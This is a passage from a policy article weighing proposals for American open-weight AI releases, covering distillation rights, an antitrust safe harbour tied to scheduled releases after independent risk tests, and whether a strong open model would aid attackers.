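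Hedlin also suggests removing the legal disadvantage by having OpenAI and Anthropic sell distillation rights, which would let American open-model developers train on their models' answers. But a seller such as Anthropic would be helping to create a free competitor, and would want a price that made up for the customers it expected to lose. Chinese developers could then train on the new model's answers too. A company might sell rights to an older model's answers, or to answers on subjects where it does little business, but it seems unlikely to sell more than that voluntarily.

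American laboratories are asking Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, so that they can cooperate against distillation and other security threats without facing claims of collusion. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes that any laboratory using this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes independent risk tests. Developers could then plan around the next American release, which they can't do while releases are voluntary and occasional.

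The schedule is the plan's best feature, because a company choosing between Qwen and an American model cares about the next version as well as the current one. But the bargain may not be enough to persuade American labs to accept the schedule. Anthropic already shares some information about distillation with its rivals, so the legal protection might be worth less to it than the revenue from a model it would have to publish.

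The answer also depends on what counts as "capable". Old models would be the easiest for the laboratories to release, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, both from the previous generation, scored below K3.1 Pro on Amazon's programming test. Small current models might be a better choice. On October 27, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 36 on the Intelligence Index, above every open model whose weights were available at the time, but Moonshot released the weights for K3.1 Pro about a week later. To keep a lead, the laboratories would have to release models close to their best.

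### Would American open models arm attackers?

A strong American open model would be as useful to criminals as a Chinese one. Hedlin acknowledges this risk but argues that attackers would still get such models if the United States stayed out of the market. Staying out would also leave other countries to use Chinese models, possibly with weaker safeguards, and give the United States less say in how developers make open models safe.

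The strength of that reply depends on what the new model can do. GLM-5.3 can already build working exploits, and anyone can download it. An American model that was no better at hacking would add little to the danger, but a clearly better one would give attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere, and the availability of GLM-5.3 wouldn't justify releasing it. The independent tests in the Manhattan Institute's plan could help determine whether a model is clearly better, provided that the testers first remove its safeguards, as an attacker would.

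The dangerous model would also still be available after a safer American one was released. Most companies might switch, but a hacker would keep using whichever model helped most. Hedlin hopes American researchers can find ways to remove dangerous abilities from a model, or build safeguards that users can't easily strip out, and share these methods with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. That would reduce the danger only if Chinese developers adopted the methods. The methods could also make the models less useful to defenders, such as the Hugging Face team that used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in at the company.

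Hedlin also argues that China would be more likely to agree to common rules if both countries had powerful open models to restrict. If only Chinese models were affected, Beijing could see the rules as an attempt to hold back its industry. That is plausible, but the United States would have to publish models powerful enough to need international rules before those rules existed.
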